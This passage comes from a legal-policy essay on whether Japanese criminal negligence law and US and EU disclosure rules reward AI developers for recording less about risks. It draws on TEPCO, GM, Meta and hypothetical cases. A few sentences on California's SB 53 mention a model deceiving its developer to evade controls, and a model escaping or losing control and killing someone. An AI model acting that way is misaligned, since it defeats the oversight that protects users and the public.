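An average of one death every two years can describe either a frequent small accident or a very rare large one, and the frequent accident is much easier to foresee. If a factory machine killed a worker every two years, its operator could hardly claim that the next death was unforeseeable. In Case C, almost every year passes without a death, and the chance of the disaster is about 0.3 per cent even over 30 years. A prosecutor who told the court that the chief executive had accepted one death every two years would obscure this difference.

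It also leaves out the harm that withdrawal would do. If the model caught enough prescribing errors to save 20 lives a year, and nothing else could do this, withdrawing it would lead to 20 more deaths a year while preventing an expected 0.5. Withdrawal would save lives on balance only if the yearly chance of the disaster were above 1 in 250.

The experts' disagreement makes the 0.5 figure even less useful. If their estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths range from 0.005 to 5 a year. A court would ask what evidence supported each estimate, as the High Court did with the Japan Trench forecast.

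The prosecution's best argument is that the company's own staff had warned of this specific disaster and the chief executive had approved their description of it. Unlike TEPCO, the developer had no legal duty to supply anything. The prosecution could add that a company should not make hospitals and power grids depend on a model and then use that dependence as an excuse for keeping it running.

The defence would respond by citing the TEPCO decision. The courts acquitted the executives even though the forecast in that case implied a chance of about 6 per cent in 30 years for any given stretch of the trench, some 20 times the chance in Case C. They acquitted because the forecast was poorly supported, so the decision does not make 6 per cent a legal threshold. But the defence could use the experts' disagreement to make a similar argument about reliability.

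In his supplementary opinion in that case, Justice Kusano wrote that a shutdown required a danger probable enough for the executives to justify the decision to the company's stakeholders. By analogy, the chief executive would have had to explain to hospitals why an estimate that many experts rejected justified shutting down a system that saved lives.

An acquittal is more likely, because the precaution was extremely burdensome and the evidence for the danger was disputed. The legal duty to supply electricity helped TEPCO's executives, but in Case C that duty belongs to the developer's customers. No court has decided whether a company can rely on its customers' duties in this way.

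### Changing one fact in Case C

Each row of the table changes one fact and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Expected deaths a year | Likelier result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Acquittal |
| The estimate rises to 1 in 1,000 | 5 | Acquittal, but less certain |
| A cheap filter exists | 0.5 | Conviction, if the filter would have worked |
| A regulator had asked for action | 0.5 | Depends on what it asked for |
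| The accused never saw the report | 0.5 | Acquittal |

**The estimate rises to 1 in 1,000.** The chance over 30 years is about 3 per cent. This is still below the figure for a stretch of the Japan Trench, and withdrawal would still cause more deaths than it prevented. But the yearly chance is ten times the limit that a government panel proposed in 2006 for reactor core damage, so the defence could no longer say that the risk was within the tolerance accepted for nuclear plants.

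The reason for the increase matters more than its size. If the staff had only changed an assumption, the experts would still disagree and the result would probably be the same. But if the estimate rose because the fault had appeared in a real control room and an operator had caught it by luck, the prosecution would have a record of the product failing in use, as in the Mitsubishi case. That record could lead to a conviction even if the staff had never revised their estimate.

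**A cheap filter exists.** This change is the most likely to reverse the result. Suppose a filter costs 2 million yen a year and would stop four out of five such blackouts. If each death counts as a loss of 100 million yen (an invented figure), the expected loss is 50 million yen a year, and the filter removes 40 million of it. Even if the true chance is only 1 in 100,000, the filter removes 4 million yen of expected loss a year, twice its cost. Under Imai's method the company should install it on either estimate, so the experts' disagreement no longer helps the chief executive much.

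The prosecution would still have to prove that the filter would have prevented this blackout, and there is obvious doubt because the filter fails a fifth of the time. But engineers might be able to remove that doubt by running the recorded instructions through the filter to see whether it blocks them. No equivalent test was possible for the watertight doors in the TEPCO case.

**A regulator had asked for action.** A request to withdraw the model by a certain date would be far more serious than a request for further study, which would change little, especially if the company had carried out the study. The Supreme Court discounted the earthquake forecast partly because the authorities had not adopted it, but in this version of Case C an authority has acted on the warning. If the regulator had also considered how withdrawal would affect hospitals and the power supply, the chief executive could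 not easily argue that it was too drastic, and a conviction would be a real possibility.

The president of the Hotel New Japan had ignored repeated demands from the fire authorities, but those demands enforced a statute. It is unclear how far a request without a statutory basis could create a criminal duty. A court might treat such a request only as evidence that the warning deserved to be taken seriously.

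If the regulator had instead asked for the company's risk estimates and the chief executive had withheld them, Justice Kusano's opinion suggests how a prosecutor could build a case. TEPCO received the 15.7-metre calculation in 2008 but did not report it to the government until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Kusano reasoned that a prompt report could have led the government to order tsunami defences. Each reactor had to stop for an inspection at least every 13 months and, in his view, could not have passed until the defences were complete. All the reactors in danger might therefore have been shut down when the tsunami arrived, although he cautioned that the government might not have issued the order in time.

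This kind of charge avoids the question of whether the executives should have shut the plant down on their own initiative. It would be harder to bring in Case C, because Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require models to pass inspections to stay in use. The prosecution would have to show that the regulator had some other power to restrict the model and would probably have used it.

If the accused never saw the report, the acquittal in Case C is more secure. Not having seen it would matter more if the cheap filter existed, because a chief executive who knew nothing of the fault could then avoid an otherwise likely conviction. But a chief executive whose job includes approving risk reports could not rely on the JR West presidents' defence, since the offence covers what the accused could have foreseen as well as what they knew.

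The hardest case is a chief executive who told the staff not to send the report. Justice Onuki's remark in the JR West case leaves room for a conviction, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether an executive's deliberate ignorance can substitute for knowledge.

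## Whether legal exposure rewards saying less

The prosecution's best evidence in Case B was the manager's own passage about the missing filter. If the manager had written only that safeguards may not always work as intended, the prosecution would have needed emails and witnesses to prove what the manager knew. If nobody had tested the old interface, the manager might not have known about the missing filter at all.

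A company can lower its legal exposure by testing less, writing less or writing vaguely. Vagueness is especially useful in Japan, because a general sense of danger does not amount to concrete foreseeability. If a lawyer replaces "the filter is off on this channel" with a sentence about imperfect safeguards, the company's staff look less like the Mitsubishi managers, who were convicted, and more like the JR West presidents, who were acquitted.

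Wording a risk assessment more vaguely doesn't change what the manager knew, and investigators may find the earlier draft. Mitsubishi's secret records helped convict its managers.

### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* describes a related problem, mainly in American law. The law generally holds people responsible only for harms they could reasonably foresee. This works fairly well between humans, who can usually guess what others will do because they share a biology and much of their experience. For example, a driver knows that people sometimes cross the road away from crossings.

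People have no such instinct for AI systems. One image classifier appeared to recognise wolves but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf photographs. A self-driving Uber car hit a pedestrian because, in Rane's account, it had no concept of jaywalking. Chatbots are even more misleading, because they sound human and people assume they understand the world as humans do. A model's explanation of itself is not a reliable check, since it can be persuasive and wrong.

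Rane concludes that ordinary users cannot foresee what an AI system will do. Every trained model is different, so someone has to test each one to find out how it behaves. If the developer keeps the model's code and data private, only the developer can test it thoroughly. But developers have little incentive to test for harm or share what they find, and competition may make them feel they have to be as secretive as their rivals, so AI harms stay unforeseeable.

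Rane's remedy is for courts to presume that an AI system behaves less predictably than a person, unless the developer rebuts this with tests and data. Developers that had tested their models and published the results would then be better protected from lawsuits than those that had not.

Rane's argument is convincing about who can test a model, but weaker about incentives. Rane offers no direct evidence that developers avoid testing, and writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models could go wrong, though their system cards include such tests. Rane also never quite says that a developer's written warning can become evidence against the person who wrote it, which is the main difficulty under Article 211. A Japanese criminal court could not adopt the proposed presumption, because it would reverse the burden of proof.

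### Not investigating, not recording and not publishing

Of these three ways of saying less, failing to investigate a danger is the worst for safety, because nobody learns of the fault and so nobody can repair it. The JR West acquittals suggest that it may also carry the least legal risk for an executive, unless a court recognises a duty to investigate or treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

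In 1999 a senior manager in DaimlerChrysler's vehicle safety office put this kind of reasoning in writing. The American regulator, NHTSA, wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles had shifted from park into reverse, and the manager wrote a memo listing the pros and cons. One "significant risk" was that the survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". Lawyers later produced the memo at a trial. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), an agreement with General Motors, quotes the memo because GM had used it to teach its own engineers how not to write.

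When staff investigate but keep no record, the person who found the fault can still try to fix it. But that person may leave, and the warning may never reach anyone with the authority to fund a repair. Keeping no record means there is less evidence, but the staff still foresaw the danger, and prosecutors can question the people involved.

If the company records a fault but does not publish it, the staff can still repair it. Outsiders lose out, including customers who could have protected themselves, competitors with the same fault, and researchers who might have seen that the company was underestimating it. Withholding it also gives little protection to an executive charged under Article 211, because the court would ask what information the executive received, whether or not it was published. Silence mainly makes a case harder to start, because prosecutors and victims' families don't know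 what to ask for.

An executive who fears prosecution in Japan gains little by withholding a report that 200 colleagues have already read. Asking fewer questions before anyone writes the report would protect the executive more, but it would also do more harm than withholding it.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

American research suggests that a company can fare worse in court for having analysed a risk at all. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave each of almost 500 people eligible for jury service one car accident scenario. The scenarios varied in whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand and, if so, what type of analysis it had used. The mock jurors decided whether to award punitive damages, which American courts can add to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

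Jurors awarded punitive damages more often when a company had compared the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent, and even a sound analysis did not protect the company. Companies that followed government practice and put a higher value on each life faced larger penalties, because jurors used that value as a starting point for the award.

Real juries have reacted in much the same way. Viscusi describes a case in which a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered changing the latch, at a cost of $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and had decided that the latch posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion against General Motors over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because GM had analysed the risk of fire and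 the cost of design changes. A company's lawyers will remember these figures even though judges can reduce or overturn such awards.

Viscusi thinks jurors in these cases compare 50 cents with the death of a particular child, when they should compare the cost of changing every vehicle with all the deaths the change would prevent. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised by the result, given the public's outrage on learning that Ford had used a similar calculation to reject an $11 safety change to its Pinto.

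The experiment measured how jurors treat companies that analyse risk, but not whether companies respond by analysing less. Awards also varied with how the analysis was presented at trial, as Viscusi (2002) found in *Punitive Damages*.

Japanese defendants have less to fear from this effect because Japanese courts don't award punitive damages, and professional judges try Article 211 cases without lay members. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of American state judges made fewer errors than mock jurors and were less inclined to expect zero risk. The jurors did particularly badly with unlikely events that would cause very large losses, which are the main subject of an AI risk report.

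Ordinary citizens do, however, sit on the review panels that sent the JR West presidents and the TEPCO executives to court. If panel members reacted as Viscusi's mock jurors did, a document that weighed deaths against benefits could help start a prosecution that professional judges would later reject. Anthropic's conclusion that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" might have this effect.

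### General Motors' list of words

Early in 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of position during driving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. GM admitted that it had reported the defect too late and paid a $35 million penalty. NHTSA attached to its agreement with GM the slides from a January 2008 training session for GM engineers.

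The slides list dozens of words for engineers to avoid in reports and presentations. Some are lurid, such as "Hindenburg", "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus". Others are words that a safety engineer needs every day, including "safety", "defect", "dangerous", "serious" and "problem". The slides suggest replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

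Part of the advice was sensible. GM's examples of unhelpful comments from people driving company cars include "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". A helpful one explains that the windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. The second comment is more useful to an engineer, and would also be more useful to a Japanese prosecutor, because it describes a particular malfunction rather than just expressing alarm. An AI developer that banned the word "catastrophic" but required staff to record exactly which filter had failed would be creating better evidence against itself.

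The list also discouraged engineers from connecting a malfunction with an injury. A manager who reads that a switch does not perform to design may not realise that someone could die. Friedman (2014), then the regulator's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that engineers and investigators needed the discouraged words to tell their superiors about a suspected problem. The agreement required GM to disavow that kind of advice in its training.

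GM also hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate the delay. He found that a draft bulletin about the ignition switch had said the cars could "stall". The version that GM sent to dealers and the regulator in December 2005 did not use the word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). "Stall" plainly described what could happen to the driver, so removing it made the warning less specific as well as less alarming.

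The World Socialist Web Site (2014) reported that several employees told Valukas they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas found no evidence of an order banning notes, so staff can evidently pick up the habit without one.

None of this proves that the list of words caused the delay. The regulator fined GM for reporting late, not for its slides. Friedman quoted a GM engineer's email from September 2012, which explained clearly that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off and that the airbags would then not deploy. GM took another 17 months to report the defect. Valukas complained that GM's committees made it almost impossible to tell who had decided anything. That confusion might protect managers in an Article 211 trial better than any choice of words.

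### Meta's research on teenagers

The most direct evidence of lawyers influencing safety research comes from the District of Columbia's October 2023 lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta handed over four internal documents and then demanded them back, arguing that they contained confidential legal advice. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits over the mental health of its teenage users.

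The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes the four documents. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew its teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the material. In the third, researchers discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned legal advice about a presentation researchers had planned to give to executives on the harmful content teenagers saw.

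Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not keep the documents confidential, because there was probable cause to believe it had sought the advice to obscure its liability. The judge did not find that Meta had committed fraud or misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

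Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite result. Field (2026) reported the federal ruling in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court noted that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court held that advice on what to research, how to describe it and whether to publish it stays confidential, so long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July the District's appeal court declined to overturn the Williams order, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026).

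The courts disagreed about whether the advice was confidential. Meta did not dispute in the District that the researchers' messages were genuine. Under the California approach, a company can get confidential advice on steering its future research away from an awkward subject, because it cannot destroy or conceal research it never did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce considers advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits routine, and cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

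The planned presentation is the part most relevant to Japan. If lawyers at an AI developer removed a specific danger from a briefing for executives, the executives would be closer to the position of the JR West presidents. The researchers would still know of the danger but might have no power to act on it.

### Reasons to disclose anyway

Meta develops AI models too, but this research was about social media. It is hard to tell whether lawyers have softened any AI developer's risk assessments, because legal advice is normally confidential, and Meta's became public only through litigation. Anthropic has left things out of its published reports, but companies can redact material for security, privacy or commercial reasons, so the omissions are not evidence of a legal motive.

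Anthropic also disclosed the gap in its biological-weapon filters, which a company determined to leave no evidence would hardly have done. The disclosure carried fairly little legal risk, though, because Anthropic had already closed the gap and had found no victims. A fault that was still open would be a harder test of candour, but the company would also have a good safety reason not to publicise it.

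*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. It notes that American courts do not excuse a company just because its competitors are equally careless. In a 1932 case, a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the required care even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer therefore needs evidence that its own practice was reasonable, which its safety records can provide. The paper also cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records of a company's risk management can substantially reduce its liability.

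This fits what Imai and the Japanese economy ministry say about careful companies, but it helps only those that act on what they write. Documenting the gap did not help the manager in Case B. The comparison with nuclear power and aviation also has a weakness, because regulators in those industries require much of the paperwork, so a company cannot gain an advantage by keeping none. Records that protect a company in a civil case may still identify the employee who ignored a warning.

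Kierans and colleagues also mention research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. They treat this as a reason to keep better records, but a defence lawyer might see the TEPCO executives' acquittal as a reason to keep fewer.

Critics of AI companies say that warnings of extreme risk are good for business, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and because strict rules could keep smaller competitors out. If they are right, companies benefit commercially mostly from dramatic, general warnings, which have almost no weight under Article 211. The legal risk comes from specific admissions about filters and access settings. A company that followed both incentives would say a lot about extinction and very little about its own faults, though Anthropic's August report does not fit that pattern.

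### How much of the incentive comes from Japan

Japanese criminal law probably gives AI developers very little reason to say less in their risk assessments. Japan's best-known recent prosecutions of executives failed, and most of the people who write these assessments live elsewhere. A lawyer in San Francisco who edits a system card is far more likely to be thinking about American courts.

An American negligence claim is easier to win than a Japanese prosecution, because the claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely than not to be true and can demand internal documents before the trial. A very specific threat can also create a duty to protect the person threatened. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that Rane cites, a patient told his therapists that he would kill a particular woman and later did so. The court imposed a duty on the therapists partly because the killing was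 foreseeable. A claimant could make a similar argument against a developer whose staff had read a user's plan to kill a named person.

Withholding evidence does not always protect a company, either. In a suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company long maintained that it did not have the data that would show the cause. The claimants hired a forensic expert who recovered the data, and the jury returned a verdict of $329 million.

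In April 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and injured six (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Prosecutors had read the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and accused it of advising him on weapons, timing and location. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing a murder charge.

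The Florida Attorney General's Office asked OpenAI for charts of its executives and managers on three dates, a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, and its public statements about the Florida State University shooting. It also asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that Attorney General James Uthmeier was considering charges against the company itself, which Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code would not allow.

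The Florida investigation began with chat logs, not with a risk report. A developer that wanted to leave less evidence of this kind would have to keep fewer logs or read fewer of them, which would make it less likely to notice a user planning an attack.

Criminal cases against AI developers do not always depend on foreseeability. A Shanghai court convicted two companion-chatbot developers of producing obscene material for profit. The case was about the content their chatbot generated, not a death they should have predicted, so a vaguer risk assessment would not have helped them.

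Japanese law mainly adds a risk to individuals. In an American civil case, the company usually pays a large award and can treat it as a cost of doing business, whereas an engineer or manager convicted under Article 211 can go to prison. Even if a company decides that candour is worth the legal risk, one of its managers might still prefer not to read the test results.

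## Duties to disclose and reforms that would protect candour

TEPCO held its tsunami calculation for more than two years and ten months before reporting it to the government. Justice Koichi Kusano suggested that prosecutors might have treated this delay as the negligent act. On that view, staying silent about a danger can be a crime, which would counter the incentive to stay silent that worries critics of the acquittals.

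### Justice Kusano's alternative charge

The Supreme Court of Japan published Kusano's opinion with its decision. He conceded that readers might find it unnecessary to discuss a charge nobody had brought, but he thought the scale of the disaster obliged him to explain what the executives should have done.

Kusano thought the executives needed strong grounds to order a shutdown themselves. Under the Electricity Business Act, however, if a plant fell short of the technical standards, the economy minister could order the operator to repair, alter or move equipment, or to stop using it temporarily. He thought the executives' most urgent duty was to pass on important safety information quickly so that the minister could use this power.

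He gave three reasons why the 2008 calculation was information of that kind. The forecast behind it came from an official body of experts and carried weight, even though not everyone agreed with it. In September 2006 the regulator had told operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines and report the results. A 15.7-metre wave could badly damage a site only 10 metres high.

As in the discussion of Case C, he argues that a prompt report would have led to a government order for tsunami defences, and that the reactors then could not have restarted after their next inspection, at most 13 months after the order. An order as late as early February 2010, about 22 months after TEPCO received the calculation in April 2008, would have been soon enough. The argument depends only on the reactors being off, so it does not require a finished seawall.

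The government's order is the hardest step to prove. Kusano wrote that a court would need to consider carefully whether the government would have issued it promptly, and whether it should have. Evidence that the authorities had not fully adopted the forecast helped the executives at trial, and it would help them here too, because it suggests the authorities might have received the calculation and done nothing. The prosecution would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the authorities would have acted.

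The charge looks stronger on foreseeability because sending a calculation to a regulator takes almost no effort, so much less foresight should be enough to require it. Kusano did not make this point, and his opinion, which neither of the other two justices joined, does not bind later courts.

### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Kusano's argument depends on a regulator that can order repairs, and Japan has none for AI models. If the developer in the Osaka case had told the economy ministry about its broken filter, officials could have asked the company to repair it, but the company could have refused.

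A prosecutor might rely on foreign regulators in place of the missing Japanese one. In June, a US government order about foreign users led to two of Anthropic's models being withdrawn worldwide. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The prosecution could argue that a prompt report to the Commission would have led to an order, that the developer would have repaired the filter for all its customers at once, and that the man in Osaka would have got no help.

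That argument has more weak steps than Kusano's. A Japanese court would also have to decide whether a duty to report to a foreign regulator is part of the care owed to people in Japan, which no court has done. The Mitsubishi decision gives the prosecution some support, since the managers' duties included answering the transport ministry accurately. But that ministry was Japanese, had asked a direct question and was responsible for the trucks involved.

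### What developers must now disclose

Three sets of rules require the largest developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 was the first such law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

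The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

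The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who follow the code send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

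| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| For the public | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For officials only | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Full framework and model report |
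| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The fines for failing to disclose are therefore much larger in Europe. A developer with revenue of $10 billion risks a fine of up to $300 million there, against $1 million per violation in California. The EU can also fine developers for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. Neither American law lets the office that receives the reports order repairs. New York will not let a large developer operate a model without a current disclosure statement, but the developer gets one by filing a form and paying its share of the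 office's costs, without any inspection of the model.

California's duty to report incidents would not have covered anything like TEPCO's calculation. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 nearly always requires that someone has already been hurt. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that finds a broken filter before anyone has misused it has no incident to report. It might have to mention the filter in its next risk summary, which could be months away.

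Much else falls outside the law, as the three worked cases show. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

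- In Case A, the developer would probably have to report the hospital deaths, because losing control of a model that then kills someone is an incident whatever the number of victims.
- In Case B, the eleven poisonings are too few.
- In Case C, the blackout kills thousands, but a model that gives faulty instructions to control rooms is neither helping with a weapon, committing a crime nor escaping.

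SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid the subject. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It applies less to the required documents, because a large developer that omits its risk summary also breaks the law.

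Two less prominent rules could matter more to a Japanese prosecutor. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but both American laws require it to keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports at least once a quarter with all officers and directors except those the report accuses. The JR West presidents were acquitted partly because information about individual curves never reached them. A Californian executive will find it harder to claim not to have been told about a danger that an employee has reported.

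### Whether "foreseeable" is an admission

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk", and New York uses the same words. The EU's definition of systemic risk refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A prosecutor could argue that a company which publishes an assessment of catastrophic risk under such a law has accepted that the catastrophe was foreseeable.

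The argument is weak because the American definition tells a developer which risks to look for, and looking for a risk does not concede that it exists. The assessment may conclude that the model cannot cause the harm. California also uses "foreseeable" to define the risks a company must manage, whereas an Osaka court would ask what a particular person could have foreseen about a particular set of deaths.

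In February 2024, the Ministry of Justice described how Japanese courts apply the test of concrete foreseeability, in slides for the Digital Agency's working group on self-driving cars. The court asks whether an ordinary person with the accused's position, age, occupation and expertise could have foreseen the result in the same circumstances, given the facts the accused knew. A definition in a Californian statute does not provide any of those facts.

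A developer's summary reporting that a particular filter failed would be just as useful to a prosecutor if SB 53 had not used the word "foreseeable" in defining "catastrophic risk". SB 53 offers no protection against such use, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The summaries and incident reports sent to the state are exempt from public records requests, which makes them harder to find but doesn't stop a court from using them. A cautious developer could state that "catastrophic risk" has its statutory meaning and that using the term is not a finding that any particular harm is likely.

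### Protecting the document or the witness

One reform would stop prosecutors from using a risk assessment as evidence against the people who wrote or approved it, provided the company had disclosed it in full. An engineer could then describe a broken filter without worrying that prosecutors would use the description against them. Criminal immunity has already drawn interest in Japan, where the agenda in the Digital Agency's *Third Meeting of the Sub-Working Group* (2024) listed its introduction as a topic for discussion.

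But such a rule could protect the manager in Case B, who disclosed the gap and then left it open for three months. Companies might also disclose everything they could think of to keep it out of court. A narrower rule would protect the assessment only if the company had taken the precautions it described, or had promptly told someone with the power to act. Judges would then have to decide whether the precautions were good enough before they knew whether they could read the document, and an anxious engineer could not predict their decision. The rule would also have to let defendants use their own assessments, because a careful one may be their best defence.

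Another approach is to separate accident inquiries from prosecutions, so that witnesses can explain what went wrong without incriminating themselves and investigators can learn from it. In the United States, for example, people suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the probable cause of an accident. A developer's staff would be valuable witnesses because few outsiders understand its systems.

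Separating accident inquiries from criminal investigations would protect what people say after an accident. Bereaved families may object that the people who know most could then speak freely and never answer for what they did. The inquiry may also produce the only expert account of the cause. The separation has a more basic limitation for AI risk assessments, which developers write before any accident. An engineer deciding whether to record a fault would gain little from a promise to protect later interviews.

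### Inatani's ladder of penalties

Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, would change what happens to the company. In *実効的な企業制裁制度の必要性とそのあり方について*, slides for the Digital Agency's working group, Inatani (稲谷, 2024) describes a "perverse effect" of liability, an idea he takes from a 1994 paper by the American scholar Jennifer Arlen. The maker of a self-driving car has almost all the information about it, so the heavier the penalty for a defect, the more the maker gains by hiding the evidence. As a result, problems tend to emerge only once they have become very bad. Japanese investigators can search a domestic company, but they may struggle to get timely evidence from a foreign one.

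His answer is to make the penalty depend on how the company behaves after it finds the problem. From lightest to heaviest, he ranks five kinds of behaviour:

1. It reports the problem voluntarily without hiding it.
2. It hides the problem briefly, then reports it.
3. It hides the problem for a long time, then reports it.
4. It leaves the problem for a long time and is found out, but cooperates with investigators.
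5. It is found out and refuses to cooperate.

Inatani adds that reporting a fault late must cost a company more than investigating it internally and reporting it promptly would have. The difference has to be large because some hidden faults are never discovered. Suppose that finding and reporting a fault costs ¥500 million, that companies pay no fine if they report promptly, and that a hidden fault has a one in ten chance of discovery. A company that cared only about money would hide the fault unless the fine for hiding it exceeded ¥5 billion. If rewards for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine of just over ¥1 billion would be enough. Inatani wants fines as high as those in other countries, along with protection, and sometimes payment, for employees who speak up.

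The model for this is the American deferred prosecution agreement. A company admits the facts, cooperates, compensates victims, pays a penalty and reforms itself, and in return the prosecutor postpones the case. If the company breaks the agreement, the prosecutor can use its admissions to convict it. In bad cases, Inatani would also have the company pay for an independent monitor. He thinks foreign companies would accept such terms to keep access to the Japanese market, which matters for AI because most of the leading developers are foreign.

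METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), from a study group that included Inatani, contains similar proposals. Members suggested that a company should escape punishment if it responded honestly to an accident, including by cooperating with expert investigators. This would link the accident inquiry to the prosecution instead of separating them. Punishment would depend less on causing the accident and more on failing to respond honestly to it, which is close to Kusano's idea of charging TEPCO's executives for their silence.

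The obstacles in Japan are considerable. Article 211 does not apply to companies, so there is no corporate charge to defer. One suggestion in the study group was to impose severe criminal liability on everyone connected with an accident, to give them a reason to make a deal. METI acknowledges that many people would rather keep the present law. The group also warned that Japan could not copy the agreements alone, because American prosecutors also rely on broad corporate crimes, enormous fines, whistleblower rewards and published charging rules. The American system also protects confidential legal advice, and Meta's case showed how a company may use that advice to steer research away from an awkward subject.

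A more serious objection is that leniency would encourage companies to be candid but discourage their employees, if employees could still go to prison under Article 211. To earn leniency, a company must investigate its own staff and hand over evidence of their wrongdoing, and the manager who wrote the frank passage in Case B would be the obvious target. The reform would need to protect people who report a danger internally and try to get it fixed, even if their superiors then do nothing.

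### Strict liability, under which ignorance doesn't help

The study group's other main proposal is strict civil liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes whether or not anyone was careless. A claimant would not have to prove what the company foresaw, so the company could not reduce its liability by knowing less about the risks. Japan's Product Liability Act does not go as far as this proposal because it does not cover standalone software.

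In Case C, a developer under strict liability bears the blackout's expected cost of ¥50 million a year even if nobody has calculated it. By doing the calculation, the developer can discover that the cheap filter is worth installing and gain ¥38 million a year. Under negligence law, the same calculation could become evidence against the person who made it.

The study group would exempt risks that nobody had identified, provided the company could prove that it had searched for them properly. It reasoned that a company cannot price a risk it has never thought of, and that making companies pay for such risks would discourage new technology. But the exemption brings back part of the reward for ignorance, because a company that finds a fault must pay for harm that it might not have had to pay for if its search had found nothing. The group recognised that some companies would pretend not to have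 noticed a problem, and wanted criminal penalties for those that gave false information. Much would depend on who decides what counts as a proper search. The group proposed certification bodies, which would need to know as much about searching for dangers as the developers do.

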